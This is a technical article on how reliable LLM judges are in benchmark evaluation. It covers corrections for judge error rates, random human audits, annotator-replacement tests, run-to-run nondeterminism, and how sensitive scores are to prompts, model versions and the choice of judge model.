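Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 grades two new systems. The first is right 60% of the time, and the judge's error rates on it are the same as before. The judge passes 62% of its answers, which the formula corrects to 60%. The second is right 80% of the time, but it writes long answers in which the judge often misses the correct result, so the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.70. The judge passes 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 60%, of its answers. The formula still uses the old sensitivity of 0.90,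 so it adjusts this to 57% and ranks the better system below the worse one.

Ameur and colleagues derive the exact error. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are s₀ and t₀ on the answers used to measure them, and s and t on the new system, the corrected score is off by

[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

In the example this is 0.80 × (−0.20) / 0.70, or −23 points. Two systems swap places in the ranking when the difference between their errors is larger than the true gap between them. Here the errors differ by 23 points and the true gap is 20. This can happen even if the judge isn't told which system it is grading, because different systems produce different kinds of answers. Having the judge grade each answer several times and taking the majority doesn't reliably help, because if the judge usually grades an answer wrong, the majority will be wrong even more often.

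The error rates of judges that grade AI agents can vary widely. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a public set of web-browsing runs graded by experts. Three judges had a sensitivity of 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of the runs, but only 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs probably differ in other ways too. Correcting each agent's score with error rates measured on the other agents gave results that were off by −19 to +10 points.

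Fiedler found a reversed comparison in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
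| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates more than doubled the mistake in the raw scores. Only PPI++ ranked the models correctly, and it overstated the lead. Sharing a judge's error rates between two systems can mislead even when the rates look similar. On mathematics questions, the models were almost exactly tied and any difference between the rates was too small to detect, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

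### Random audits

Ameur and colleagues recommend labelling a random sample of each new system's own answers. The chance of labelling an answer can vary, as long as it is known and never zero. The estimate is

corrected score = (1/N) Σᵢ [ mᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − mᵢ) ]

Here N is the total number of answers, yᵢ is the human label for answer i, and mᵢ is a prediction of that label made from the judge's verdict and features such as length. Rᵢ is 1 if a person labels the answer and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability that a person labels it. If a person labels an answer that had a one-in-ten chance of being labelled, it counts ten times in the correction, because it also represents nine similar answers that nobody labelled. On average, the corrections cancel any errors in the predictions, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is bad. The prediction for an answer must not use that answer's own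 label. When every answer has the same chance of being labelled, the method is essentially PPI.

People can label answers at a higher rate when judges disagree about them, as long as every other answer still has some chance of being labelled. The best rate is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance that a person would pass the answer. People should therefore label answers with a p of 0.7 about twice as often as those with a p of 0.95. This helped only slightly in Ameur and colleagues' simulations, where labelling every answer at the same rate gave a variance less than 8% above the best possible.

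The audit itself made a much larger difference. In a simulation with four agents, reusing one pair of error rates gave errors of up to 24.5 points and never produced the correct ranking in 250 attempts, even though the rates were exactly right for the runs used to measure them. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 1.6% of the time. With random audits, the average error for each agent was below 0.3 points, and the intervals contained the true score about 94 to 95% of the time.

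Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each kind of run is a poor substitute for auditing the new agent's runs. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 types by length, task and use of tools. With 600 labels, the types with enough labels to measure the judge covered only 21% of the new agent's runs, and the typical error was 19 points. With 4,800 labels, the typical error was still 8 points. Auditing 12% of the new agent's runs reduced it to about 2 points. These results come from partly synthetic data with simulated verdicts, and they assume that the expert labels are correct.

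Auditors are often tempted to stop as soon as the result looks clear, but ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid if people keep checking them. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated a 95% interval after each of up to 3,000 runs, it contained the true score at every check in only 53.5% of simulations. They give a wider interval that remains valid whenever the audit stops, and it contained the true score at every check in 99.5% of simulations. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops another such method, which also uses the judge's verdicts to help choose which answers to label.

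### Can a judge take an annotator's place?

Some researchers want to use a judge in place of another human annotator, for example to label a large dataset. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for when this is justified. They point out that ordinary agreement figures don't settle the question, because no one has established how much agreement is enough.

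The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge or that annotator agrees more closely with the rest. Suppose Ana and Ben call an answer good, Cara calls it bad, and the judge calls it good. With Cara left out, the judge matches both remaining annotators and she matches neither, so the judge does better. With Ana left out, she and the judge each match Ben but not Cara, and the tie counts for both.

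For each annotator, the test compares the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person with the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. The judge wins if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. It passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. Because of the allowance, a judge can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because a judge is cheaper than any of them and saves the most when it replaces an expert.

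They tested six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, while five of the six passed on a set of articles about climate change. The result also depended on which quality was being rated. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on colour but had trouble with shape.

The original test requires the same annotators to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, it allows disagreement (1 minus alpha) to rise by a tenth. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the labels that include the judge's must have an alpha of at least 0.56, with enough data to rule out a larger fall. About 100 items are often enough.

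Of 201 combinations of a judge and a dataset, 71 passed the test with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The number rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each judge's best prompt, though trying several prompts gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. On an image dataset with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of a model and a prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. A judge that answers at random can pass when people hardly agree with each other (a human alpha below 0.1), so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

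Calderon and colleagues conclude that researchers can rely on the annotations of a judge that passes. That is reasonable for individual labels but goes too far for comparing systems. Both tests pool the items and measure how closely the judge matches people overall. A judge could pass and still score one system slightly too high and another slightly too low, which could reverse a close ranking. Its scores would still need to be corrected using human labels on each system's answers.

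### When the labels contain errors

Every correction moves the score toward the one the labellers would have given if they had labelled everything, so the corrected score depends on who they are and is only as good as their judgement. Narayanan's judge had a correlation of 0.55 with expert ratings of summaries and 0.04 with crowdworkers' ratings. By the PPI formula, 100 expert labels combined with the judge would give the same precision as 143 expert labels alone, while the judge would save almost no crowdworker labels.

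Random mistakes do limited harm. Suppose labellers get 5% of good answers and 5% of bad ones wrong. A system that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right 77% of the time (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05). More labels will narrow the margin of error around 77%, not 80%. If the labellers make mistakes at the same rate for every system, the gaps between systems shrink by a tenth but the ranking stays the same. A developer who knows the labellers' error rates, perhaps because experts have checked a sample, can recover the true 80% by using the Rogan–Gladen formula on the labels themselves: (0.77 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 0.80.

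Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any cheap rater, including crowdworkers. If the crowd's majority verdict is right no more often than the system being graded, even unlimited crowd labels can at most double the value of each expert label.

Mistakes that the labellers share with the judge are the most dangerous. In the earlier example of 100 technical reports, 20 contained a serious error, and the graders and the worse judge missed the same 10. PPI would make no correction for bias and would estimate that 90% of the reports were sound, when the true figure was 80%. It would also estimate ρ as 1, which implies that the developer needs almost no labels.

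## If the same judge grades the same answers again, does the score come back?

Every correction for a judge's bias starts from one set of verdicts. If the same judge graded the same answers again, some of those verdicts would probably change, even with the judge's randomness switched off. The average score usually changes much less. Whether the conclusion changes depends mainly on how close the systems' scores are.

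### Three words with conflicting definitions

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), is the main reference for terms in physical measurement. It defines repeatability as how closely measurements agree when the same people measure the same thing with the same procedure and instrument, in the same place, within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the places, people and instruments differ. In an intermediate case, the procedure and place stay the same, but the measurements span a longer period and other things, such as the instrument's calibration, may change.

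The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives badges to computing papers whose results other people have confirmed, took its definition of repeatability from this vocabulary, but its other terms differ. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" if a different team gets it using the authors' materials, and "replicated" if that team uses materials it developed independently. ACM's replication is therefore closer to what metrologists call reproducibility. ACM swapped the meanings of the two words in 2020, so older computing papers may use them the other way round.

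For model-graded scores, repeatability means getting the same result with the same judge, prompt, settings and answers. Reproducibility means getting the same result after a stated change, such as a new prompt, judge version, judge model or team. Replicability, the most demanding kind of reproducibility, means getting the same result when another team builds the whole evaluation itself.

Two results can count as the same without being identical. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) requires only that results agree within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment, and that any differences leave the paper's main claims unchanged.

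### Verdicts, averages and conclusions

Suppose a judge grades the same ten answers twice:

| Answer | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9–10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | 60% |
| Second run | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | 60% |

Four of the ten verdicts changed, but two changed in each direction, so the score stayed the same.

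Changes rarely cancel out exactly, but they tend to cancel out roughly. Because the two runs have identical settings, a verdict is as likely to change from pass to fail as from fail to pass. If a share f of N verdicts changes between two runs, and the changes are independent of one another, the score typically moves by

√(f/N)

With 500 answers and 5% of verdicts changing, this is √(0.05/500), or one percentage point. With 5,000 answers it is about 0.3 points.

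A movement of one point wouldn't change the rank of a system that leads by ten, but it could easily reverse the order of two systems half a point apart. A small movement in the overall score also doesn't help people who use the individual verdicts, for example to choose answers for a training set, because the judge's mistakes don't cancel out in that use.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. Even with a fixed model version and a temperature of zero, which should make the replies identical, the same prompt often gets different replies in practice.

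One reason the score can change is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. A forum summary of work on this problem, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer can't store such a small change to such a large number. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

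The original article, by Horace He and others, appeared in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. It argues that the order of additions varies mainly because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up long sums, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. Many people had instead blamed the unpredictable times at which a chip's parallel processors finish, but the article argues that a model's calculations usually contain no step where this timing matters. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the article's observation that the batching effect also occurs on chips other than the graphics processors that run most models.

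These differences are tiny and usually harmless. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, one can change which token the judge outputs. Everything the judge writes after that may then be different, including its verdict.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists two other likely causes. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token to only a few of their parts, and the other requests in a batch may affect which parts handle it. A provider may also run the same model on several generations of hardware. Users can't see any of this, and Ayyagari didn't test how much each cause contributes.

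Developers can make a model's output fully repeatable, but this slows the model down. He and colleagues rewrote the main calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B then gave identical output in 1,000 runs, but the server produced about 61.5% less text per second. The team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the loss to about 34%.

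Another drawback is that a single request for repeatable output slows down every other request in its batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which this cut the server's output by 56%. Its system instead generates text at full speed, checks it afterwards and redoes whatever fails the check, so the extra work depends on how many requests need repeatable output. *CoRun* (2026) pads the calculations to control their size and shape, which makes most of the rewriting unnecessary. On three large models, it was 15% to 324% faster than the method that rewrites the calculations. It works best when a server has many requests at once and all need repeatable output, as when a judge grades a benchmark.

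Someone who runs an open model on their own machines can choose to make this trade-off for repeatable output. *LLM-42* reports that such output is still largely confined to debugging and verification, so people who use a commercial judge usually have to accept some variation.

### Four judges, ten runs each

Ayyagari, a researcher at Google, measured how much a judge's grades vary between runs when its version is fixed and its temperature is zero. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. All four ran on Google's cloud platform. Ayyagari generated answers from ten models on three benchmarks once, saved them and had each judge grade them ten times, so any difference between runs came from the judging. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline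 model. On MT-Bench, it gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10.

The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs in which the verdict on a comparison differs, averaged over all comparisons. Ten runs make 45 pairs. On MT-Bench, where the judge doesn't compare answers directly, Ayyagari counted how often the lead between two models on a question changed, including changes to or from a tie.

| | Arena-Hard flip rate | AlpacaEval 2 flip rate | MT-Bench lead changes | MT-Bench average mark |
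|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% | 7.64 |

The lead changes are for the first question in each MT-Bench conversation. The judges saw the second question without the first, and their marks for it were less stable.

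Most verdicts never changed. On Arena-Hard, Gemini's verdict changed between runs on 12.5% of comparisons. Two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time on those comparisons, and about 5% of the time overall. These comparisons seem to have been mostly close calls rather than rare slips. Ten runs make 45 pairs, of which 9 (20%) disagree if one verdict differs from the rest, and 25 (56%) disagree if the verdicts split evenly. Only 26% of the comparisons with changing verdicts had a single differing verdict, and half were split 3 to 7 or more evenly.

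Haiku looks about 40 times as stable as Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard, but part of the difference may come from the platform reusing saved replies to repeated requests. Ayyagari didn't prevent this reuse, which would lower the flip rate and may have happened more often for some judges than for others. The flip rate also depends on what the judge is comparing. In a pilot with 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Haiku compared two closely related Gemini models, and its flip rate was 2.9%, about 20 times its rate in the main study. The pilot also used a different verdict format, which may also explain some of the increase. Gemini's flip rate as a judge is specific to its settings too, because it ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed.

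### What happened to the rankings

Gemini's changes of verdict hardly affected its rankings. On both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, its top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Some lower rankings changed between runs. On AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick (39.6% win rate) finished ahead of Llama 3.3 70B (39.3%) in six runs and behind it in four.

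Haiku had by far the most stable verdicts, and on Arena-Hard its overall ranking changed least between runs, but its top five was less stable than Gemini's. Two models were nearly tied for fifth place, so a few changed verdicts could replace one with the other. The models in Haiku's top five differed in 36% to 56% of pairs of runs, depending on how exact ties are broken. Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in 51% to 62% of pairs, and Sonnet 4.6's top five in 53%. Each judge's first-place model stayed the same in every run.

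Repeating a run on the same prompts can't show whether a ranking would hold on different prompts. Ayyagari estimated this with a bootstrap, which draws 500 prompts at random from Arena-Hard's 500, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It then picks one of the ten runs for each prompt and recalculates the scores. Two neighbours in the ranking count as indistinguishable if the higher one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of 20,000 such draws.

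Ten models make nine neighbouring pairs. With Gemini as the judge, six pairs were indistinguishable on Arena-Hard and four on AlpacaEval. To find out why, Ayyagari varied the prompts and the runs separately:

| Indistinguishable pairs, out of nine | New prompts only | New runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Arena-Hard | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Arena-Hard | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Arena-Hard | 5 | 4 | 6 |
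| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Arena-Hard | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AlpacaEval 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, AlpacaEval 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AlpacaEval 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Adding the judge's variation to that of the prompts made one more pair of neighbouring models too close to separate in only one of the seven cases. A perfectly repeatable judge would therefore have left almost as many pairs too close to separate. The exact number depends on how similar the ten models are.

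A rough calculation, ignoring ties, helps explain why the prompts matter so much more. If a model wins half of its comparisons, the variance of a single verdict on a random prompt is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The variance from the judge changing its verdict between runs is half the flip rate, or about 0.025 for Gemini. So the judge contributes about a tenth of the variance in the model's score, and the choice of prompts contributes the rest. The judge contributes a larger share of the variance in the gap between two similar models' scores, because changing the prompts tends to move both scores in the same direction.

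### The same answers with another judge

On Arena-Hard, replacing the judge changed the ranking more than repeating a run did. Ayyagari compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. Between two runs of the same judge, it averaged 0.90 to 0.98. Between different judges it was lower:

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
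|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | not completed |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | not completed |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | not completed |

A tau of 0.64 means the two judges put about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, and 0.42 means about 13. The Arena-Hard figures may overstate or understate the disagreement, because a length limit cut off about 13% of the answers and judges may have treated unfinished answers differently.

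Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings of models that people would expect from the models' generations, sizes, public rankings or places in a company's range. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the older Opus 4.1 on Arena-Hard in all ten of Gemini's runs, but in only five of Haiku's runs and four of each Sonnet judge's. A developer who used only Gemini would have thought this result repeatable.

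Gemini was also the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. It did so in every run, while the three Claude judges always ranked Qwen3-235B higher. Gemini may favour its own answers, or the judges may have disagreed about the unfinished ones. Two of the expected orderings failed with every judge, so those expectations may have been wrong. Ayyagari chose the 15 comparisons, so they don't show how often published comparisons would fail.

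### A judge with the randomness left on

An average score can be very stable even when the judge's settings make its grading random. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, contains 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 items, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular award. A program pairs each item in a model's answer with the most similar item in the reference answer, and the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, decides whether they match. The score for each question, called F1, combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of the reference items that the model found.

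Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had the judge grade three models' answers five times at a temperature of 0.7:

| | Lowest score | Highest score | Questions with the same score every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3465 | 0.3473 | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2794 | 0.2811 | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2526 | 0.2536 | 89.9% |

Between 10% and 14% of the questions changed score at least once, but no model's average moved by more than 0.0017. The averages were stable largely because the benchmark has 9,045 questions. Even if a tenth of them had gone from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 between two runs, the average would typically have moved by only √(0.1/9,045), or 0.0033. The actual movements were smaller, probably because a changed verdict usually affects only one item in a list.

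Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that the variation is far smaller than the gaps between models. This is true of the three models they regraded, but not of every pair of models in their results. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.204 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.203, so another run could plausibly reverse their order.

### Repeatable and wrong

Grading the same answers again can reveal random error, and averaging many runs reduces it. Neither helps with systematic error, such as giving every long answer ten points too many, because that error recurs in every run.

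The nine people in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, whose ratings of 300 answers agreed so closely, provide a good standard for checking this. Two small judges graded the same answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Same mark in all three runs | Correlation with people | Average difference from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | +23.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | +9.5 points |

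Llama was the more repeatable judge but agreed less well with people on both measures.

Making a judge perfectly repeatable can also make a result look more certain than it is. Gemini put Llama 4 Maverick ahead of Llama 3.3 70B in six runs out of ten, so a developer can see that the two are nearly tied. If Gemini's output had been fully repeatable, one model would have come out ahead all ten times, without giving the developer any better reason to prefer it. Only the small gap between the two win rates would have shown how close the models were.

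## Does the result survive a new prompt, a new version or a different judge?

Few teams that reuse a benchmark keep its judge exactly as it was. They shorten the prompt, move to a newer version of the model, or switch to another company's model. Any of these can change verdicts, but so can running the same judge twice. To measure the effect of a change, researchers have to subtract the disagreement that rerunning the original judge would have produced.

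### Eight prompts for one comparison

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, made this subtraction on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, using the same answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, throughout. The judge was a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. It compared each pair of answers in both orders and gave one of five verdicts each time, from −2 (o3-mini much better) to 2 (GPT-4.1 mini much better). GPT-4.1 mini won a prompt if the two verdicts averaged above zero, and the models tied if the average was exactly zero. The overall score is 50 plus 25 times the average verdict, so 50 means the models are level.

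Yorke varied three parts of the judge's prompt. The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own or a set that put accuracy first. The judge either explained its reasoning or gave only a verdict. Half the prompts also described the task as coding assistance. That makes eight prompts, each of which Yorke ran at least twice. These are some of the results, compared with Arena-Hard's original prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Change in score | Outcomes changed | Excess over reruns |
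|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 point | 21.2% | |
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 35.0 points |

The last column shows the percentage of outcomes that changed when switching prompts, minus the average percentage that changed when rerunning each prompt. For example, rerunning changed 21.2% of outcomes with the original prompt and 5.6% with the verdict-only prompt, an average of 13.4%. Switching between the prompts changed 41.6%, or 28.2 points more.

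Putting accuracy first changed over a quarter of the outcomes but hardly moved the score, because the changes in each direction mostly cancelled out. The choice between these prompts therefore makes little difference when comparing the two models, but it matters a lot to anyone who uses the individual verdicts.

The verdict-only prompt also changed the score, from 53.45 to 49.36, turning a slight lead for GPT-4.1 mini into a near tie. The change came mainly from extra ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes. Only 4.0% of outcomes switched from a win for one model to a win for the other. Leaving out the reasoning may not be the cause, because the shorter prompt also dropped the instructions to write an answer before judging and to correct mistakes. Yorke had almost no independent labels, so the study can't show which prompt gives better verdicts.

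These rates are probably higher than usual, since Yorke deliberately chose two closely matched models. Rerunning the original prompt changed 43.4% of ties, but only about 5% of the outcomes with the widest margins. Small changes can still alter a model's place in a crowded ranking. In three runs with the original prompt, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models.

### The same question in other words

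Yorke's prompts asked for somewhat different things. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested instructions that were meant to differ only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They gave 880 items to 25 judges from eight developers and calculated

effect of rewording = (agreement between two wordings) − (agreement between repeats of one wording)

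Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The loss was 5.7 points for true-or-false questions, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. The loss was greatest for coherence, largely because a five-point scale offers more ways to disagree. When they reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points.

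Models from one developer tend to share habits, so the researchers also calculated the uncertainty treating each developer's judges as a group. Only the losses on coherence and true-or-false questions were then clearly above two points, the smallest loss they considered important. They chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results. No independent reviewer checked that the paired instructions ask for the same judgement, so some of the loss could come from slight differences in meaning.

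This measure can make a noisy judge look insensitive to wording. Suppose a judge always passes an answer under one wording and always fails it under another. Repeated verdicts under the same wording always agree, and verdicts under different wordings never agree, so the effect is −100 points. If a noisier judge passes the answer 70% of the time under the first wording and 30% under the second, repeated verdicts under the same wording agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and verdicts under different wordings agree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The effect is only −16 points, even though rewording has again reversed the more likely verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

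The software around a model can create this noise. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence through a direct connection, its ratings matched 99.8% of the time when the same prompt was repeated and 79.2% of the time when the prompt was reworded. Through an agent program that sent the items in batches of 50, the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%. The judge was much less dependable through the agent program, even though the effect of rewording shrank from −20.6 to −12.4 points.

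Other material in the prompt can matter more than the wording of the instruction. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges detect that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. Given only the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the prompt also included a line from an incomplete record, which wrongly listed the old standard as in force, it detected only 1. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. When the line was presented as an unverified note, both judges detected most of the citations they had missed because of it, but they also raised false alarms again.

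### Two accurate judges, two different scores

Judges that are about equally accurate can still give the same answers different scores. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* tested ten reasoning models as judges of 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to very difficult questions. The judges had the correct answers, and each used three prompts of different lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. Across all 60 combinations, accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%.

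The researchers define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are passes for wrong answers. It was 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a difference of 56.1 points. This concerns only the few verdicts that were wrong, but it is enough to move a score. The published error counts imply these totals for each judge's 3,600 verdicts:

| | Accuracy | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Effect on the score |
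|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 208 | 6 | +5.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 65 | 93 | −0.8 points |

The same answers would therefore score 6.4 points higher with the first judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured answers from a related model. Prompt length had a smaller effect. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, which by the same arithmetic lowers the score by 1.9 points. Reasoning effort made almost no difference.

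The error counts depend on an answer key that came partly from the judges. If at least 90% of the 60 combinations agreed on a verdict, the researchers treated it as correct, so a mistake that nearly all the combinations made isn't counted as an error. The researchers decided the verdicts on the other 47 items by hand. On those items, two judges that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

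Changing the judge model can also change many verdicts while barely moving the score. Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept Arena-Hard's original instructions. The score moved by 0.18 points, but 38.3% of outcomes changed, 19 percentage points more than in a repeat with GPT-4.1. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 35.0% of outcomes changed and the score fell by 3.97 points. Some of the difference may come from the software and settings, which varied between the companies' models.

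The best judge under one design may not be the best under another. When the ten reasoning models rated how toxic sentences were, using 12 combinations of prompt and rating scale, GLM-5.3 agreed best with people in four combinations but ranked as low as ninth in two others. Prompt improvements don't always carry over. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) graded how well AI agents used software tools. A detailed rubric brought one judge 4.8 to 6.5 points closer to a program's scores for one agent model. With another pairing of judge and agent model, the gain was smaller, and on hard tasks the rubric reduced agreement.

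### A new version with different standards

Teams often treat a new version of a model as the same judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this with 12 judges and 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, and registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the main data. The Portuguese essays came from practice for Brazil's national school exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. Each judge graded every essay three times. These are the changes in the average mark for the same 977 Portuguese essays:

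| Old version | New version | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They don't follow a pattern that a developer could correct for in advance, since one update raised the scores Sonnet gave and the next lowered them by much more. All the judges ran on Amazon's platform, so part of each change could come from the platform rather than the model.

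Sunkavalli calls a judge's general harshness its severity. The most generous of the 12 judges, Llama 3.3 70B, marked 30 points above the human scores on average, and the harshest, Sonnet 4.6, marked 189 points below them. The usual agreement figures hardly show this 219-point range, because every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the judges' average marks spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking instructions, the judges' order from generous to harsh stayed much the same in Portuguese (Kendall's tau 0.89), but less so in English (0.56).

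The audit also measured halo, which occurs when a rater's overall impression of an essay affects the marks for separate qualities such as grammar and argument. Sunkavalli now considers it an open question whether judges show at least as much halo as trained people. The planned comparison suggested that they do, but it used judges' marks on Portuguese essays and people's marks on English ones. When Sunkavalli had the judges mark the same English essays on the same qualities as the people, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. In a further test with six judges, asking for each mark in a separate request roughly halved the halo.

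Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five updates. This contradicted a registered hypothesis that updates would change severity but not agreement, so that ordinary agreement checks would miss them. But agreement can't show whether a judge has become harsher or more generous. A more direct check is to have the old and new versions mark the same essays. In simulations based on the audit's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

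Providers can also change a model without changing its name. To detect this, Sunkavalli had every judge mark the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start, partway through and at the end of data collection, and found no such change. The check also showed that Claude Sonnet 4 had stopped answering, though any other request to it would have shown this too. The provider had closed the model to accounts like Sunkavalli's.

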